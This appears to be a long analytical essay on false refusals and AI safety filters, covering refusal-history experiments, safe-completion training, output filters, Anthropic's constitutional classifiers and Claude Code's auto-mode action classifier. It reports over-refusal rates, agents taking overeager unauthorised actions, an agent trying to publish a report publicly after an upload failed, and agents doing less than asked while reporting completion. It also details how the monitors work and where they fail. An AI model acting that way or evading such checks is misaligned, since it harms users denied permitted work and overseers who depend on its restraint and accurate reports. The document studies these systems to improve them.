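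| Model | No earlier refusals | 5 refusals | 20 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 4 4B | 15.7% | 20.4% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.8% |

Without earlier refusals, six of the seven models refused fewer than 1% of ordinary tasks. After 20 earlier refusals, the smaller Llama model refused about one in seven, while Qwen3 30B still refused fewer than 1%.

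The verdict therefore depended on the history of the conversation as well as the task. History can be a good reason for caution, since an agent that has already done some harm has less of its limit left, and a bank clerk would be wary of a customer who had just asked for help with 20 frauds. But checking a balance does no more harm after 20 refusals than before them. If the model refuses only after them, the examples have changed its estimate of the harm but not the actual harm.

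In a real conversation, one false refusal might make the next more likely. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because all the refusals in the history were responses to harmful requests.

The refusal examples made the models safer on the researchers' own benchmark of 400 harmful tasks, where the models avoided harm in 90% to 99% of cases. But on AgentHarm, another benchmark, the same examples reduced Qwen3 30B's safety rate from 63% to 22%. That model's low rate of false refusals is therefore not evidence that it had learned to tell harmful tasks from harmless ones.

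All seven models also avoided harm more often after a history of ordinary tasks. The smaller Llama model did so in 5.7% of cases when the harmful request came first and in 57.8% when it came after 20 ordinary tasks, though the best model gained only 9 points. The models' average accuracy on two tests of tool use hardly changed, whereas the refusal examples lowered it by 4.3 and 2.4 points. Sun and colleagues call the weakness at the start of a conversation the cold-start safety gap, and they recommend giving an agent five to ten ordinary tasks before users interact with it. Tests that present each request in a new conversation measure an agent only at that starting point.

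### Training on the safety of the answer

In 2025, OpenAI changed what it rewarded in safety training. Earlier models learned whether to comply or refuse. With "safe completions", the model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. It then practises on further prompts, and two other models score each response for helpfulness, h, and safety, s, from 0 to 1. The reward is

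r = h × s

Suppose a flat refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, a general overview scores 0.6 and 1, and detailed harmful instructions score 1 and 0. Multiplying the scores gives rewards of 0.1, 0.6 and 0, so training favours the overview. The safety score acts as a veto only when it is zero. A slightly unsafe answer that scored 1 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety would earn 0.8 and beat the overview. Similarly, a slightly unsafe option can still win when a safety heuristic penalises it rather than ruling it out.

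Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise matched models, one trained to refuse and the other trained to give safe completions. Human reviewers rated 13% of the first model's responses unsafe and 10% of the second's. They found the second model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the first's in 30%. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to give safe completions. 10% of its responses were unsafe, compared with 15% of o3's, and reviewers found its response more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so the matched models are better evidence for the method.

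These main results include helpfulness scores but no false-refusal rate, so they don't show how many wrongly refused requests the model now answers. Helpfulness, as scored by an automated grader, rose most on malicious prompts, where the model now offered safe alternatives, and only slightly on harmless and ambiguous prompts.

The method can also withhold information that a legitimate user needs. When asked the fireworks question that o3 had answered in full, GPT-5 refused to give the numbers and suggested consulting manufacturers' data and a licensed professional. Someone preparing a licensed display would have got less help from GPT-5 than from o3. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more limited change that keeps the existing boundary for refusals and adds explanations and constructive alternatives. In search terms, this improves the fallback without changing the pruning.

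### Filters that read the answer

A separate filter can judge a model's answers without retraining the model. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, built one, OutGuard, for models that take both images and text. It reads the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while generating an answer) and predicts whether the answer will be harmful. It was trained on finished answers that five other models had labelled by majority vote. OutGuard has a classifier for each layer of the model and combines the votes of those that did well on validation data.

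The table compares it with an existing filter that judges the input, using the model LLaVA. The researchers also retrained that filter on OutGuard's labels. The unseen data came from datasets that neither filter had trained on.

| Filter | Test data: harmful missed | Test data: harmless blocked | Unseen data: harmful missed | Unseen data: harmless blocked | XSTest: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
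| Judges the input | 0.3% | 62.5% | 0% | 82.2% | 88.4% |
| Same, retrained on answer labels | 9.5% | 11.2% | 12.2% | 27.9% | 70.8% |
| OutGuard | 5.5% | 7.5% | 2.1% | 20.8% | 58.4% |

Most of the reduction in wrongly blocked items came from the new labels, since the retrained filter achieved it too. OutGuard improved on the retrained filter in every column. But both let through more harmful items than the original filter, and OutGuard still left most of XSTest's harmless questions unanswered.

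The middle columns also overstate how much users gain. Li and Zhan count any answer that isn't harmful as acceptable, including the model's own refusal of a harmful request. They therefore count it as an error when a filter blocks such a request, even though the user would have received a refusal either way.

OutGuard took about 0.2 seconds to check each answer, while the input filter took 0.003 seconds to check each request. The model also has to generate an answer even if OutGuard then blocks it.

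### Separating what looks harmful from what is

Training can also target the confusion that leads to false refusals. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations to tell harmless prompts from malicious ones. The classifiers did this well in general, but they classified most of the harmless prompts from OR-Bench as malicious. Making the model refuse everything on the malicious side will therefore block these harmless prompts too.

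Lu and colleagues explain how training causes these refusals. Teaching a model to refuse one prompt changes its probability of refusing another, roughly in proportion to how similarly the two prompts affect the model's parameters. Harmful prompts and harmless ones that look harmful have very similar effects, and ordinary safety training leaves that similarity almost unchanged.

One proposed remedy adds a stage before safety training. This stage uses 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts to move the model's activations for the two groups apart at a middle layer, while the later layers stay fixed. Ordinary safety training then teaches the model to refuse harmful prompts, with less effect on its responses to harmless ones.

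| Model | Harmful prompts answered unsafely, before → after | OR-Bench harmless prompts refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28% → 19% | 28% → 17% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5% → 6% | 66% → 29% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7% → 9% | 41% → 15% |

Here "before" means safety training without the extra stage. False refusals and unsafe answers both fell in the smallest model. In the other two, false refusals fell by more than half, but unsafe answers rose by one or two points. The XSTest results improved even more, but they are weak evidence because the model had trained on those prompts.

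Simply adding the XSTest prompts to ordinary safety training helped less, reducing Qwen2.5 7B's refusals on OR-Bench only to 47%. But the extra stage lowered accuracy on some knowledge tests by several points, and an automated judge preferred the resulting answers in only about 46% of comparisons for the two larger models. All three models are small, so the method may work differently on the much larger models that companies deploy.

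### From refused requests to lost tasks

XSTest and OR-Bench present one request at a time, but an agent may make dozens of decisions before it finishes a task. The share of tasks it fails depends on how often it wrongly refuses a step and whether those errors are concentrated in the same tasks, as in the earlier calculation for plans with 50 checks. It also depends on what happens after a refusal. For example, an agent that refuses halfway through moving files may leave them in two places.

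In the refusal experiment, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by 8 points on one test of tool use and by 20 on another with 20 refusal examples. The model's refusal rate of 14.8% would not have predicted either loss.

Sun and colleagues found a larger discrepancy when they trained Qwen3 4B on AgentAlign, a set of 18,749 examples of refusing harmful tasks and completing harmless ones. The model's safety rate on AgentHarm rose from 60.8% to 100%, but its accuracy on tasks that need several correct actions in a row fell from 64% to 17%, because it had largely stopped using its tools. The AgentAlign paper reported little loss of ability, but its test used AgentHarm's harmless tasks. Sun and colleagues used harder tasks and checked whether the agent left the simulated system in the correct final state.

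## Deployed systems: classifiers that screen requests to a model

A company that runs a model can use its own traffic to measure how often ordinary requests are blocked, which benchmarks such as OR-Bench can't show. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published such figures for its classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers. A classifier can block an exchange even when the model would have answered.

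### Two stages instead of one

Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this system increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced this pair with one classifier that reads each answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run. They then reduced the cost with a two-stage screen, in which a cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more accurate and more costly classifier. The average cost per exchange is

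first-stage cost + share escalated × second-stage cost

In the initial version of this screen, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange it checks, the screen uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units per exchange. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that, so the best way to save more was to reduce its compute further.

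The final version uses a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model already computes as it writes. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The first stage therefore adds almost no compute. With 5.5% of traffic escalated, the total is about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure. With a more efficient second stage as well, the system used about one-fortieth of the compute of the single classifier that read every exchange in full.

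Escalating a harmless request costs only some computing time, so the first stage can afford many false alarms. Suppose it flags 5.5% of harmless requests and misses 2% of harmful ones, while the second stage would flag 1% and miss 5%. If their errors are independent, the results depend on how the designers combine them:

| Block a request if | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
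|---|---|---|
| the first stage flags it | 5.5% | 2% |
| the second stage flags it | 1% | 5% |
| both flag it | 0.055% | 6.9% |
| either flags it | 6.4% | 0.1% |

In an invented example with two screening stages, blocking only requests that both stages flag removes most false positives, but a harmful request gets through if either stage misses it. Real classifiers often make the same mistakes. If the two stages' errors overlapped as much as possible, requiring both flags would block 1% of harmless requests and miss 5% of harmful ones, so the first stage would save computation without improving accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other.

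Their final system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's score for each escalated exchange and blocks if the total is high enough, so it doesn't strictly require both flags. Suppose positive scores indicate harm and the cutoff is zero. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the total is 0.75, and the system blocks an exchange that the classifier alone would have passed. Combining the scores can catch some harmful exchanges that the classifier misses, but not those that the probe fails to escalate.

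The screen also runs while the model is writing, and one flag stops the rest of the answer, so a long answer has many chances to be wrongly blocked. To reduce this risk, Cunningham and colleagues train the probe on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens, which makes a single odd word less likely to stop an answer.

### Measured flags and missed harms

The final system ran on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 1, 2025, in a shadow deployment, which recorded its verdicts without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% reported for the original system.

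The two-stage design doesn't explain most of that fall. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it flagged only 0.073% of production traffic. The final system flagged slightly more traffic than the single full classifier (0.038%) and the earlier two-stage screen (0.036%), and its main advantage over them was that it needed less compute.

The 0.05% figure is the share of all queries that were flagged. Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, so it is not a measured false-positive rate. Anthropic describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries, which is nearly the same number if harmful queries are very rare.

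Misses are harder to measure because nobody knows how many harmful requests got through. Anthropic instead paid people to attack the system. They found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, while attackers of the older design had found 13 in 695,000. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding at most one. The result is encouraging, but one weakness is too few to estimate how much safer the new system is.

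### Ten harmful requests in a million

Even when a screen has a low false-positive rate, most of its flags can be wrong. Suppose that 10 of every million requests are harmful, and that a screen catches all 10 but wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. It would make about 500 false flags, so only 10 of its 510 flags, or 2%, would be correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.38%, it would make about 3,800 false flags, and about one flag in 380 would be correct.

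The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. If 1,000 requests per million were harmful instead of 10, two-thirds of the same classifier's flags would be correct. With 10 per million, the designers would have to reduce the false-positive rate to 0.001% to make even half the flags correct. A classifier that does well on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests may therefore produce mostly incorrect flags in use.

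Five hundred false flags in a million requests matter because most of them fall on people who work on subjects that sound dangerous, rather than on users at random. Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and the separate classifiers to the same refusal rate on general conversations, and found that the probe still flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

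On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with much broader classifiers. The screen tested on Sonnet 4.5 targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, most requests about biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of approved organisations.

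When a classifier flagged a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user received a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is not comparable with 0.05% of queries, because one session can contain many requests. If each session had 20 requests and flags were independent, a rate of 5% of sessions would mean that about 0.26% of requests were flagged.

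Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the designers set the classifiers to flag some requests they knew were probably harmless. They call this a safety margin, and they made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In the disk-space example, this would correspond to lowering the veto threshold from 5 to 3, which catches more hazards but also causes more false prunes.

The filters soon drew sharp criticism from users, according to The Decoder's article *Claude Fable 5*. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on detecting and responding to attacks. In July, Anthropic added a stricter cybersecurity classifier, which flagged harmless coding and debugging requests even more often.

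A separate safeguard limited help with developing advanced AI models, at first without telling the user. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If each of those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, it would affect roughly 30% of their requests. After researchers protested, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the interventions visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Without a notice, users don't know to try another model and are less likely to report mistakes that engineers could correct.

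### Making the filter more precise

The first large reduction in blocking came in August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. The designers rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment on the rules, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5 could then help with more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5.

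Fallbacks fell by 85%, but some of the requests that used to trigger them may have been harmful. Anthropic says only that it checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research (work that can help either a legitimate researcher or an attacker). Without the rates at which the old and new classifiers miss harmful requests, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from more accurate classification and how much from a looser threshold.

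In September, Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool, Claude Code, could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for weaknesses in software, but not to write code to exploit them. Blocking such a search would now be a false positive, although it had followed the rules in August.

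Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was also more capable at cyberattacks. The new model's classifiers were still more likely to intervene than those on Opus 5.

The current version, Fable 5.2, came out on November 9. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. They still block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), exploit writing, and most biology research. Opus 4.8 answers blocked cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests.

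If the two reductions in biology fallbacks are comparable, fallbacks are now at 9% of their level at launch, since 15% remained after August and 60% of those remain now. Anthropic considers the safeguards just as strong, so a reduction this large suggests that most of the original biology blocks were false prunes. But the tests covered different periods and models, and users who expected to be blocked may have stopped asking.

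### What users lose when a weaker model answers

A planner that rejects its only good option can lose an unlimited amount of value, as the proofs on overestimated costs showed. Rerouting a harmless request to a fallback model limits the loss to the difference in value between the two models' answers. If Fable 5's answer would have been worth 10 to the user and Opus 4.8's is worth 8, rerouting the request loses 2, whereas refusing it loses 10.

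Tests by Vals AI, an independent evaluator, show how much classifier blocks can affect a model's scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports two sets of scores for Fable 5. In one, Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable 5's classifiers blocked, and in the other, every block counted as a failure.

| Test | With fallback | Blocks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
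| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index (overall score) | 75.14% | 74.92% |

On GPQA Diamond, the fallback model raised the score by 37.6 percentage points. Without its classifiers, Fable 5 could have scored at most 6.8 points higher than it did with the fallback, which would have been a perfect score. But developers who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's API received a refusal instead of a fallback answer unless they had set up a retry with another model.

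The overall index fell by only 0.22 points when blocks counted as failures, because few of its tasks triggered the classifiers. But Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A biology laboratory could find the model unusable, even though a software company might hardly notice the loss. If 1% of users are biologists and the fallback makes every answer they get 30% less useful, the average loss over all users is only 0.3%. Designers who watch only the average could conclude that their filter does almost no damage, so they should also measure the loss for each group of users.

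It is harder to measure how much a fallback reduces performance on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long practical tasks, Fable 5 completed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. When the classifiers diverted a task to Opus 4.8, the success rate was 17.6%. The tasks the classifiers flagged, which included science tasks, may have been easier or harder than the rest, so the 5.2-point difference does not isolate the effect of diversion.

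OpenAI's GPT-5.5, used here as a rough check on task difficulty, completed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 had handled alone and 24.0% of the full set, so the diverted tasks were apparently no harder for GPT-5.5. That makes it more likely that diversion hurt results somewhat, but Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 may have different strengths. The switch also happened partway through a task, so Opus 4.8 may have benefited from Fable 5's earlier work or had trouble continuing it.

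Running the same model with and without the classifiers is a better test. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1, which share the same underlying model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a critical blog post, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the gap reflects tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of the cybersecurity safeguards intervened. According to paddo, none of the tasks involves cybersecurity, which would make every intervention a false positive. Chance could account for some of the 5.1-point gap, since each score has a standard error of about 2 points and the difference has a standard error of up to 2.8 if the errors are independent.

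A fallback can also do harm. paddo quotes a finding from Anthropic's safety report that the weaker models answer some requests that Mythos 5.1 alone would have refused. Anthropic therefore measured Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks as slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone. When a classifier diverts a request, the stronger model cannot refuse it. A fallback is safe only if the weaker model reliably refuses harmful requests or can't give answers that do serious damage.

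### When blocking is worth it

Anthropic gives two reasons for having blocked so much at launch. Misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic, and waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Even biologists lost little compared with a delay, since they could still use the older models, and most other users got a better model sooner. But this second reason supports a broad filter only until a better one is ready.

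The first reason can justify overblocking even after release. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, V the value of answering it if it is harmless, and L the loss from answering it if it is harmful. On average, answering gains (1 − p)V and loses pL. If blocking gains and loses nothing, it is the better choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)V, which means when

p > V/(V + L)

If L is 1,000 times V, the designers should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. In the base-rate example, 10 of 510 flagged requests were harmful, and blocking all of them is worthwhile if L is more than 50 times V. So a filter can be worth having even if 98% of its flags are wrong. But the rule applies to each request separately. If some of the flagged requests are school homework with almost no chance of causing harm, the designers should let those through, whatever the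 average chance of harm among flagged requests.

When blocked requests fall back to a weaker model, V should count only the extra value of the stronger model's answer, and L only the extra harm that answer makes possible. A good fallback reduces V and so justifies blocking at a lower probability of harm. But if the weaker model could do the same damage, L is zero and blocking prevents no harm. Anthropic added the stricter July classifier after outside researchers reported getting cybersecurity help from Fable 5 that the safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic tested several weaker models on the same tasks and found that they could do them too. By this rule, blocking those tasks prevented little harm, although the classifier may also have stopped more dangerous ones.

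Nobody knows L precisely. Suppose the designers think L is probably 100 times V but see a 1% chance that it is a million times V. The average is then about 10,100 times V, which lowers the blocking threshold from about 1% to about 0.01%. Almost all of that average comes from the 1% chance of a catastrophe, much as a single theory that predicts harm can determine whether Bengio and colleagues' guardrail blocks an action.

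The rule gives absurd results if the designers set L high enough. In the base-rate example, a request chosen at random has a 0.001% chance of being harmful. If L is more than about 100,000 times V, the rule would block even that request, which means closing the service to everyone. Designers who defend a broad filter by pointing to a possible catastrophe therefore need to say roughly how large L is and why the same reasoning doesn't justify blocking every request.

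The designers also need accurate estimates of very small probabilities. As with audits of pruned branches, this takes large samples. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.01% of requests of one kind are harmful, they would have to check about 30,000 and find that all were harmless. The text of a request also doesn't always reveal the user's intent. Designers leave a wide safety margin partly because of this uncertainty, and better data should allow them to narrow it.

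V is also uncertain, and a single value for all users would hide how much it differs between them. A slightly worse answer hardly matters to someone who wants a quick explanation of a virus. But a security team trying to stop an attack may suffer serious damage if a filter diverts its requests to a weaker model, so blocking can cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent.

The value of an answer also depends on where else users can get one. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. If an equally capable model is available elsewhere, legitimate users lose little when they are blocked, but blocking also prevents little harm because attackers can switch too. Without such a model, blocking stops the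 attacker but leaves legitimate users with nothing as good. A lack of alternatives therefore raises both V and L, so it doesn't by itself show that a filter should be looser.

Designers can avoid some of this conflict by giving legitimate users an alternative that attackers don't have. Anthropic does this with verification programmes, through which organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply to use Mythos. Verifying a user lowers p for the same request, so the same rule can justify answering an approved laboratory and blocking an anonymous user. In September, only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. The company had expanded both programmes by November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A researcher whose organisation doesn't qualify still gets the weaker model's answer, even if the request is harmless.

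## Deployed systems: a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions

The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 judge what a user asks and what the model answers. Anthropic also uses a classifier to judge individual actions by Claude Code, its coding agent, which reads files, edits programs and runs commands on a user's computer. In "auto mode", this second model checks the riskier actions before they run. A block removes one action and whatever would have followed from it, but the agent can try something else. This makes auto mode the closest match among deployed filters to pruning inside a plan.

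The match isn't exact, because Claude Code acts while it is still searching, like the agents in real-time search. After a block, it has to find an alternative from its current state, and its earlier actions may already have changed the files it is working on.

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked the user to approve most commands. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users accepted 93% of these requests, and many stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. The main alternative was to turn off all the checks. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default on most individual and team plans in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has been the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan since version 2.1.283.

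### Which actions the classifier checks

Most actions never reach the classifier. The agent can read and search files without a check, since this changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project folder, where version control lets the user review the changes later, and run commands that the user has allowed with a narrow rule, such as one for a particular test. Claude Code suspends broader rules, such as one allowing every shell command, when auto mode starts. The classifier checks nearly everything else, including other shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

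These exemptions save time and also prevent false blocks on the actions that make up most of a programmer's routine.

The classifier applies more than twenty default rules to the actions it checks. They cover irreversible deletion, sending private data elsewhere, weakening security, and changes to systems that other people use. Its decision also depends on what the user asked for. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tries to delete branches from the shared server. The classifier should block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

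A more specific request can change the classifier's decision. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, asking the agent to clean up a repository does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history, but asking it to force-push a particular branch does. A few rules apply no matter what the user requests.

Whether an action is acceptable therefore also depends on what people have requested or agreed to. In the disk-space example, deleting the shared volume would be fine if everyone who used it had agreed and the owner had asked for exactly that. Anthropic tested a version of the classifier that saw the agent's actions but not the user's messages. This version let through fewer dangerous actions than the others, but it blocked actions that the user had plainly requested.

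The classifier does not receive the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. This keeps the agent from arguing for a bad action, and it keeps hostile text on a web page from influencing the verdict. It also removes some evidence that an action is harmless. If the agent looks up the number of a job and then cancels that job, the classifier can't determine whether the number came from the lookup or from a guess. Anthropic accepts this drawback. When its engineers gave the classifier the explanations and outputs as well, it did worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

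### Two stages and their error rates

The classifier has two stages, like the screen for requests, but here the same model runs both and reads the same text each time. In the first stage, the model is instructed to err on the side of blocking and gives a one-word verdict. If the verdict is to block, the model reasons through the case in the second stage before deciding. Claude Code blocks the action only if both stages flag it.

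Anthropic's engineers tested the classifier on three sets of actions in March 2026. The first set was harmless actions from a sample of 10,000 that employees had run through Claude Code. The second was 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had tried to do something dangerous that the user had not authorised. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
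|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that the first had flagged, and about 11% of the overeager ones. Without the second stage, the classifier would have blocked one harmless action in twelve, which would have made long tasks almost impossible to leave unattended.

The false-block rate is measured more precisely than the miss rate. A rate of 0.4% in 10,000 actions is about 40 false blocks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%. The 17% miss rate is about 9 of 52 cases, which gives an interval of about 9% to 30%.

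Neither interval accounts for differences between these samples and other people's work. The overeager actions were ones that an employee had rejected or someone had flagged afterwards, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. The harmless actions came from one company, whose employees may state their wishes more clearly than other users or may have told the classifier more about their systems. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that auto mode blocked 22 of 111 acceptable actions and missed most of the overreaching ones.

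The figures are also eight months old. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. Its rules have also changed many times since March.

### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a message that the action did not run, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. The message also includes a reason, which in most sessions is only the name of the rule that applied, such as "Data Exfiltration", according to Anthropic's current documentation. In September, the reason in most sessions was only "Blocked by classifier". A more informative message should help the agent choose an acceptable alternative instead of guessing what was wrong with the first attempt.

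If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In March, a run with no user to ask ended at that point. In current versions, the agent skips the blocked action and keeps working on whatever else it can do.

The limit of twenty matters mainly in very long sessions. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach it after about 5,000 checked actions, even if it never tried anything harmful. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar reviewer, but according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it stops after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Occasional false blocks spread over a long run would almost never reach the ten-in-50 limit.

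Users can correct a false block by approving the action and letting the agent retry it, stating more exactly what they want, or adding a rule for the future. Each takes little time if the user is at the computer, but an agent wrongly blocked at midnight may have to wait until morning.

Claude Code also blocks an action when Anthropic's servers run the check but return no verdict, for example because the check timed out. These blocks don't reflect the classifier's judgement, but they affect the agent in the same way as a false prune.

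### From blocked actions to lost tasks

If errors are independent, a false-block rate of 0.4% gives a run with 100 checked actions a 33% chance of at least one false block, by the earlier formula for plans with many checks. If every false block ended the task, about a third of such runs in auto mode would fail.

Most of these errors do little harm because the agent can take another route. Anthropic's engineers write that a false block makes the agent retry once, after which it "usually finds an alternative path". They don't say how often that happens, and the table shows how much the effect of false blocks depends on it.

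| Checked actions in the run | Meets a false block | Meets one it can't get around, if half of reroutes succeed | Same, if 90% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 100 | 33% | 18% | 4% |
| 500 | 87% | 63% | 18% |

OpenAI reports, as a rough figure, that Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of its reviewer's denials (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The figure includes correct denials as well as mistaken ones, so it doesn't show how often Codex recovers from a false block. Recovery may be easier then, because the agent's original aim was acceptable, or harder, because a reviewer that misunderstood the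 aim may also reject the alternatives.

Only 7% of the Codex actions in the sample needed a review, so at that rate a run with 100 checked actions would contain about 1,400 actions. Claude Code uses different rules to decide which actions to check, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of actions its classifier sees or whether its sample of 10,000 actions included exempt ones. If half of the 10,000 were exempt, the false-block rate per checked action would be 0.8%, and 55% of runs with 100 checked actions would have at least one false block.

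Rerouting fails when every way of finishing the task includes the blocked action. If a user asks the agent to update a live website, the agent has to deploy the new version, but the classifier blocks production deployments by default. The agent can prepare everything else, but a person has to approve the deployment or give a more specific instruction. The filter isn't globally safe for that task because it prunes every acceptable plan.

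It also fails when the alternatives share the feature that caused the first block. By default, the classifier treats any destination outside the project and its repository as external. Suppose the agent has to save a report in the company's own cloud storage, which nobody has listed as trusted. The agent may try two upload tools and then a script, and the classifier may block all three because the destination is the same. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated denials for one destination usually mean that the classifier lacks context.

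These errors are correlated, which makes the limit of three blocks in a row more useful. If false blocks were independent, three particular actions in a row would all be falsely blocked about once in 16 million attempts. Three consecutive false blocks therefore almost certainly have a common cause, which the agent can't fix by trying again. A person can often fix it by adding the storage to the list of trusted destinations, and that one entry removes the whole group of errors. After several blocks, Claude Code also offers to draft such a list from the project's files and the agent's recent commands.

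Even when the agent finds a way around a block, the alternative can be worse than the blocked action. In the disk-space example, the agent clears the caches because it can't delete the old builds. The agent might also do less than the user asked and report the task as finished.

*AgentGuard* (2026) added 15 learned guardrails to a coding agent, and reviewers compared runs with and without them. The guardrails prevented an abnormal action in 129 runs. In 100 of these, the agent still did all the harmless work, but in the other 29 it left undone some work that it could have completed safely. In another 26 runs, the guardrails led the agent to leave harmless work undone without improving safety. The paper identifies continuing safely after a block as the main remaining challenge, because the agents often gave up on work they could still have done.

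The guardrails also made seven runs less safe by introducing abnormal behaviour that did not occur without them. An agent that can't do a task in the obvious way looks for another way, which may be worse. Anthropic describes a case in which an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the report on a public website. Auto mode blocked that attempt. The upload failed because of a technical fault, but a false block could also lead an agent to look for alternatives. The classifier could then miss something harmful in each new attempt.

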